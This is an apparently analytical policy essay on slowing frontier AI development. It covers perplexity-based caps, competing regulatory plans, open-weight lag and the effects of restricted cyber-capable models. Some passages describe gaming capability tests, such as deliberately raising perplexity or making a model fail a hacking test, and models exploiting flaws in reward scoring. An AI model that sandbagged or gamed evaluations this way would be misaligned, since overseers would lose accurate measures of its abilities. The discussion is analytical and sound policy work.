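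Kaplan supports the first objection with evidence from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss near 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lorica gives o3, which has roughly the same loss, a score of 149. Epoch AI has estimated that the best models gain 16.6 points a year on its public index. If a point means about the same on both versions, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 equals about 11 months of progress at the frontier. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a loss limit of 0.90, it would not have stopped OpenAI from building o1.

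This is a decisive objection to a limit on loss alone. It is weaker against what Pachocki wrote, which also mentions unspecified "other measurements". According to overfeed.news, Pachocki notes in the essay that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

A developer gaming a ceiling on ability wants its model to look worse than it is, the reverse of gaming a benchmark. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains a Z, but can be arbitrarily capable at everything else.

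A subtler version would be hard to notice in the average loss. Suppose a symbol makes up one token in a thousand, and a developer trains the model to give it a probability of e^-60, practically zero. The symbol then adds about 0.06 (60/1,000) to the average loss. A model that would otherwise measure 0.70 would measure 0.76, and the developer could undo the change after the test. Inspectors who looked at the loss on each token would catch this particular trick, but someone outside the company who sees only the average would miss it.

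Stein-Perlman thinks a developer could easily raise perplexity while barely hurting the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, agrees that a developer could trivially sabotage the score on a known text, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. A developer could also make a model fail a hacking test on purpose, so any limit on ability has this problem when the developer runs the test itself.

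Kaplan's last objection is that if a cap stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more money and computing power into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit any flaw in the program that scores its answers. The danger is plausible, but it is at least as good a reason to limit both kinds of training as to reject a cap.

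### Comparing laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so their published figures are not comparable. Anthropic's tokenizer also produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out, and this lowers the loss per token even if the model is no better at predicting the text.

For example, suppose two companies' models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 700. One company's tokenizer splits the file into 1,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 0.70 per token. The other's splits it into 1,300, which gives 0.54. A rule that barred both companies from going below 0.69 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both models the same score. In reply to Davidmanheim, several OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment was not hard and that OpenAI had not made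 a specific proposal.

A shared test text is harder to arrange. If companies know the text in advance, they can train on it or make their models predict it badly. Ivanov used texts written after the models' training data ended, and an outside body could likewise use new texts for every test.

Differences in training data would still distort the comparison. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) estimated how much of the improvement in pretraining from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better model recipes. They trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, on different combinations of each year's public recipe and dataset. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. At this small scale, better data reduced the compute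 needed for the same result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Better data therefore seems to be the largest source of developers' gains, and differences in data are also what make their losses hardest to compare.

A company can more easily use a private text to track its own models than to compare them with a competitor's. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this limitation as acceptable at first, because the most useful information is the change from one model to the next within a family. Tracking that change could support a rule that each company slow down relative to its own past, but the rule would favour whichever company was ahead when the rule took effect.

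### How much a cap could slow progress

Ivanov estimated how much models would keep improving if their pretraining loss stopped falling. The data cover 19 open-weight reasoning models, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, that came out between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the log-perplexity of each pretrained model in a way that does not depend on its tokenizer, then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

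score = a + b × (log-perplexity) + c × (release date)

Here c is how fast scores rise among models with equal perplexity. It came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models had improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

About half of the progress would have continued with loss held fixed, so a model under the cap would gain about 14 points over two years instead of 27. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.75, so the cap might remove anywhere from a quarter to about two-thirds of the progress. The choice of text hardly mattered, because perplexities on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated. This makes Ord's worry about code less serious, though it could still apply to OpenAI's models.

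Ivanov says a cap could "at most" halve the speed of progress, because companies would react to it. They would move staff and chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and the 6.9 points a year would probably rise. But that figure may be too high. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of their progress at fixed loss may depend on better pretraining elsewhere, which a cap on everyone would hold back. The result is based on only 19 models, and Ivanov is not sure that it applies to the most capable closed models at all.

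Slowing development to half speed could still be worthwhile. Whether it is enough depends on how quickly methods for monitoring and controlling models improve, which Ivanov's estimate does not cover.

### Competing plans for slowing development

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a broader plan on 30 November. According to The Next Web's "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get", they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring this with Pachocki's perplexity. The Rupture Brief reports that they also revealed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, at what they called "a real competitive cost". In their essay, they name no outside body to verify that companies keep to the limits. Altman also links the discussion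 of perplexity to the standards that companies promised to develop under the White House Accord.

Kaplan would use loss as one of several measures and place outside evaluators inside the companies. These evaluators could examine capability scores and reinforcement learning as well as loss, and check whether a developer had tampered with a test.

Amodei wants Congress to set the rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the five principles for legislation that Amodei published in November. Developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and audits, and give evaluators access similar to that of employees. A "speed limit" would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

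| Plan | How it would hold development back | Who would check |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Successive limits on ability, with perplexity as the suggested measure | No outside body named |
| Kaplan | Loss combined with other measures | Outside evaluators inside the companies |
| Amodei | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and government power to block training | Outside testers, resident evaluators and the government |

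The wait in Amodei's plan would last perhaps 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company builds a new generation every four months and needs each one to help build the next. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about six months and a 90-day wait to about seven, so the company would build about two generations a year instead of three. The effect would be smaller if the company could make good progress with its older models during the wait. This rule doesn't require anyone to know which abilities appear at which loss, but someone still has to decide when a model counts as much stronger than the last.

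Stein-Perlman objects to any plan that restricts only the most capable models, because researchers keep finding better methods while the limit holds. Progress can then jump when the limit ends or another country steals those methods. Lorica notes a similar concern in Anthropic's reply. Stein-Perlman would rather cap the computing power available for AI work, which slows experiments as well as training runs. Stein-Perlman's second choice is a delay before companies deploy models. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until everyone had agreed on rules.

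### Objections to slowing down

Opponents question the motives of the companies that propose these rules. The Axios article "AI leaders beg" reported in December that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that the regulated companies shape for their own benefit. Large companies can afford risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than new competitors can. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the response outside Anthropic as chilly.

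The objection has some force against costly duties that apply to every developer. It is weaker against a wait that begins only when a company builds a much stronger model, because the leading companies would usually face that wait first. A leader could still benefit, however, because a competitor that would otherwise have overtaken it would also have to wait.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is also suspicious of Amodei's position but does not oppose regulation. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf thinks the industry should not police itself, a criticism that applies more strongly to OpenAI's plan, under which companies would measure their own models, than to legislation with outside inspectors.

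The other main objections are that developers elsewhere may not slow down and that people lose the benefits of better models in the meantime. Amodei accepts both as real drawbacks. In the September essay, he warns that failing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, and writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure came only a few years later. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a medical discovery by no more than that, but over four generations of models the delays could add up to eight months to a year.

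## What a release restriction achieves

A release restriction mainly gains time. Other developers will probably reach the same ability sooner or later, and some of them will publish their weights. The restriction does lasting good if somebody uses the interval to make the ability less dangerous, for example by repairing the software that a hacking model could attack. As a rough formula,

benefit ≈ T × V

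where T is the time until people can get a comparable ability without the restriction, and V is the future harm that defenders remove in each month of that time. A restriction also postpones attacks during T, which is worth something by itself. But attackers who wait four months and then find every target as weak as before have lost little.

Either factor can be close to zero. T is close to zero if anyone can already download a comparable model. V is close to zero if defenders have no access to the restricted model or cannot fix the flaws it finds.

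### How far open-weight models lag behind

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured T for open weights with the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, a lag of 64 days.

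After a release, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi was 64 days behind on release and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it still led the open-weight models. Release-day figures therefore make the lag look shorter than it usually is. They also vary a great deal. Amazon's Ergo, an American model published on 1 December, was 175 days behind on release.

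Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from January to late May 2026, and the average was four months. The method favors open models. To account for uncertainty in the index scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. Six months fits better with the average gap of 8 points, since the best models gain 16.6 points a year and need almost six months to gain 8. Even six months may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't release all their best models.

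For many restrictions, a model's hacking ability matters more than its general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short exercises, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months in 2025. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) measured GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, with their own index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

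| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on release day (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, on 3 December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, average for January to May (Epoch AI) | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Short hacking exercises (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Long simulated attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
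| Hacking index (Lee and Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether the hacking lag is shrinking. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag stays constant. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag on METR's time horizons at about 4.4 months. In that time, the horizon of closed models grows 1.74-fold if it doubles every 5.5 months, or 2.3-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months, the faster doubling time that METR reported in November.

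The measured lag is only an estimate of T. It comes from a period when the leading closed models were on sale, so other developers could train on their outputs. Researchers at Graphistry suspect that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 this way, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If they are right, withholding a model from everyone might gain more time than the measured lag. But a competitor can shorten T by releasing its own hosted model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, though with safeguards and weaker hacking skills.

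### A worked example

Suppose that Anthropic had reserved Fable 5.1's abilities for defenders from 1 September until Kimi's weights came out 64 days later. Defenders would have needed that time to fix flaws as well as find them. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that large technology companies with early access to Mythos Preview took a median of 22 days from registering a flaw to publishing it, usually together with a fix. At that speed, a company would have had to register a flaw by 13 October to publish a fix before the weights came out, which leaves 42 days for searching.

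With a six-month lag, about 183 days, the company would have 161 days for searching. The lag is less than three times as long, but the search is almost four times as long, because the repair time comes off both. A better formula is therefore

benefit ≈ (T − R) × V

where R is the time a repair takes and V now counts the harm removed by each month of searching. If R is longer than T, the benefit is about zero. Outside researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to prepare a fix, and one that used all 90 would not finish a single repair within Kimi's 64 days. Customers must then install the update, which adds to R.

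### Three views on when to restrict

People who favour precaution start from the fact that nobody can recall published weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some models may soon be dangerous enough that developers should not publish their weights, at least at first. It does not call for all models to be closed, and considers other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers access. AISI, which does not call for a ban, also describes the misuse risk from publishing a highly capable hacking model as "persistent and irreversible".

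Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on small probabilities. Suppose a four-month delay costs users $2 billion in lost benefits, and a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. If testers have a 50% chance of finding the danger during those months, the delay prevents an average of $2.5 billion in harm, which is more than it costs. If the chance of harm is 2%, the delay prevents an average of only $1 billion, which is less than it costs. Nobody can measure the difference between 2% and 5% for a new kind of harm, so people who agree on everything else can disagree about the delay.

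In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call for evidence of marginal risk before a release is restricted. An analyst using their method names a specific threat, then assesses how serious it already is without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then estimates how much risk open models add and how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier studies of misuse and found most of them incomplete. For instance, a study might show that a language model gives information about pathogens without checking whether a search engine gives the same information.

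In its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time. It also recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act, including by restricting access, if the risks grew.

Measuring only the risk a model adds avoids blaming it for dangers that exist anyway, but the result depends on the baseline. If every release raises attackers' chances by 15% over the previous one, each increase may look too small to justify a restriction, even though five releases double the chances. An analyst can catch this cumulative increase by also comparing each model with a fixed earlier date. Evidence of harm also usually arrives after publication, when a restriction can no longer help with that model.

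In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) prioritise resilience. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, and doubt that governments can keep a useful ability scarce as the cost of building it falls. They argue that a model often cannot recognise misuse, since a marketer and a fraudster may both ask for a persuasive email and differ only in how they use it. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters and software updates. They also worry that attempts to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and make society more fragile, since so much would depend on a few systems.

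Resilience works against every model, including stolen and foreign ones, but defences take time to build. A temporary restriction can provide that time. The views conflict less over hosted models with loose restrictions than over publishing weights.

### Trials in biology

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested marginal risk directly. In summer 2025 they gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. They randomly assigned participants to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

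This trial is much better evidence than a quiz, because the participants had to do the work with their hands. It is also some reason to discount the large gains in trials where people only write plans, such as the one Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A trial with about 76 people in each group and a base rate of 6.6% would fail to detect a doubling of that rate roughly seven times in ten. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.6.

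Models have improved a lot since then, so the result does not rule out that late-2026 models help novices substantially. It also does not apply to trained scientists, who are less limited by laboratory skill and may benefit more from advice. Repeating the study with current models would settle part of this, but those models would again be several months old by the time the results were available.

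A delay helps defenders less in biology than in software. In a few months, companies that make DNA to order could improve their checks on customers, but developing and stockpiling vaccines against unknown threats takes far longer than the current lag. Restricting a biologically dangerous model would therefore mostly postpone the danger, unless developers of open-weight models also held back such models.

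### Evidence from cyberattacks

Attackers already use AI in real operations. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, that was carried out almost entirely by AI. It also reports that suspected Chinese actors used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Neither case shows what a release restriction would have changed. Booz Allen is a consultancy that urges more spending on this kind of defence.

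A better test came when open models approached the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building attacks on real flaws. In August, Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and it published the model's weights about two weeks later. If the two results are comparable, Anthropic's restriction gained nearly five months before a model with similar ability had open weights.

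In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that little had visibly changed in the month after Z.ai published those weights. He had concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's own weights in April would have been "more or less fine", with more incidents but no step change in risk. Several reported hacks and a rush of critical flaws in widely used software followed, and people called the rush "Black October". Lambert still largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word.

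The argument had a weakness even before October. By the time GLM-5.3 was available for download, owners of important software had been using Mythos Preview to repair their code for almost five months. One would expect a quiet September whether the danger had always been small or the restriction had worked. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to know how many of the flaws repaired in those months could have been found and exploited with GLM-5.3.

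Lambert also points out that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn unreleased Firefox fixes into attacks, producing a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page before their browsers updated. The experiment also shows that fixing software carries a risk, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Software companies can reduce that risk by delivering updates sooner, whatever AI developers decide about releases.

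Reassuring test results can go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July American and British government testers ran Kimi K3 on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never ran arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best closed models without safeguards did so on 20 tasks on average. In Z.ai's tests a month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the benchmark and Kimi K3 32.2%. Z.ai achieved the improvement solely by training GLM-5.2 further, without pretraining a new model.

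### What defenders did with early access

Mosk compared the software flaws that 13 American organisations, most of them large technology companies, disclosed before and after they got Mythos Preview. Most of the comparisons used a control group of 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms already barred from all its models. Disclosures by the organisations with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or about 36 extra flaws per organisation each month. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even more sharply, and Mosk found no sign that repairs slowed.

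Mythos probably did not cause all of that increase. The rise was only about 40% when compared with 26 large companies outside China that lacked early access, and that estimate is less certain because it covers only the first two months. Flaws found by the organisations' own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which is strong evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders, who had no access to Mythos, roughly tripled and made up more of the total increase than the staff's findings did. Many of these outsiders were newcomers and may have been using public AI models.

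Mosk also found that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the group's flaws within a month of disclosure, and that this share then fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese companies. Much of the fall comes from the rise in disclosures, because twice as many disclosures with the same number of attacks would halve the share. In the comparison with other large companies, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The study therefore gives good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers, and weaker evidence that early access reduced attacks. The drop was largest for zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public learns of them, as one would expect if defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them.

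The record for volunteer-run software is less encouraging. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws it has found in open-source projects. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 entries by early November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. The ledger had gained almost 12,000 entries since September, but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

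These figures understate the repairs because the ledger covers only open-source software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck traced 442 officially registered flaws to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. It found that attackers had exploited two of them and takes this as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers, but the number would also be low if the flaws were fixed early.

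Large companies with paid security teams seem to have used the time well, while many small projects could not keep up. Another month of exclusive access does little for a volunteer who already has hundreds of unread reports. Anthropic's partners had also found many more serious flaws in the first weeks than they had disclosed, so some of them may also be limited by how fast they can repair flaws. V therefore depends heavily on who gets access and whether anyone pays for repairs.

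### The costs of restriction

Restricting a model's release deprives people of what it would have done for them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, cites speech models for the Māori language and an app that East African farmers use to diagnose cassava disease without a phone signal. These are good reasons not to restrict open models in general, but weaker objections to a rule covering only the few most capable models, since the cassava model is small enough to run on a phone.

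Some benefits depend on having a strong model's weights. A hospital or government office can run an open-weight model without sending data to a provider, and the provider cannot alter or withdraw the model. Researchers need weights for some safety work, including some at AISI. Special access to a hosted model can meet some of these needs, but the developer then decides who studies it.

Restriction also gives the chosen organisations an advantage over their competitors. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview, while nine others in Mosk's comparison group were not. Independent researchers who earn rewards for reporting flaws had no access either. Those who had previously worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products.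 As a result, software that Mythos had not examined got more attention.

The customers of excluded companies may have lost more. The Chinese companies in the study include the router makers TP-Link and Tenda, whose products people use in many countries. An attacker who takes over a router can use it to attack others, so barring its maker from the best defensive tools also leaves people outside China less safe. But to give the excluded companies access, Anthropic would have had to trust them with a model that is equally good at attack.

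Users can switch to models with fewer safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when the testers asked again. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A biologist whose harmless questions Fable blocks, or a security tester whose application Anthropic turns down, therefore has a cheap alternative. When such users leave, the developer can also no longer notice the few who mean harm. Restrictions do the least damage when they are narrow and no open model is nearly as capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese developers training their open models for security work while some American competitors slow their releases.

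### Verified users, filtered data and delayed weights

Developers can reduce these costs by restricting only some users, some abilities or the first few weeks.

| Measure | What people can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified users | Approved defenders get the full ability and everyone else a guarded version | Ends when a comparable open model appears, and excludes people who are hard to verify |
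| Filtered training data | Anyone can download and adapt the model | Works poorly for skills that overlap with useful ones |
| Delayed weights | Anyone can use the hosted model at once and download it later | Protects only if defenders can finish repairs during the delay |

Verifying users lets a developer restrict a release while still giving the strongest tools to people who repair software. The benefit depends on how many of those people qualify. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Project Glasswing with another access programme and created three tiers. Security experts welcomed the faster discovery of bugs but said that repair remained the bottleneck. A wider programme gives attackers more accounts to steal and more chances to pass as defenders, so a developer has to keep monitoring use after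 approval.

Filtering the training data is the only one of these measures that still works after a model is published. It seems to work much better for biological knowledge than for hacking, so a developer could filter out biology data and use other measures for hacking.

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it sold access to the model and let selected security partners test it in controlled environments. The delay cost Z.ai little, because customers could already pay to use the hosted version. Two weeks may be enough to discover that a model is far more dangerous than expected, but not enough to fix many software flaws. Even the companies in Mosk's study took a median of 22 days to publish a flaw after registering it. With a two-month delay, a company working at that speed would have had about 38 days to search for flaws, and many volunteer projects would still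 have needed help fixing them.
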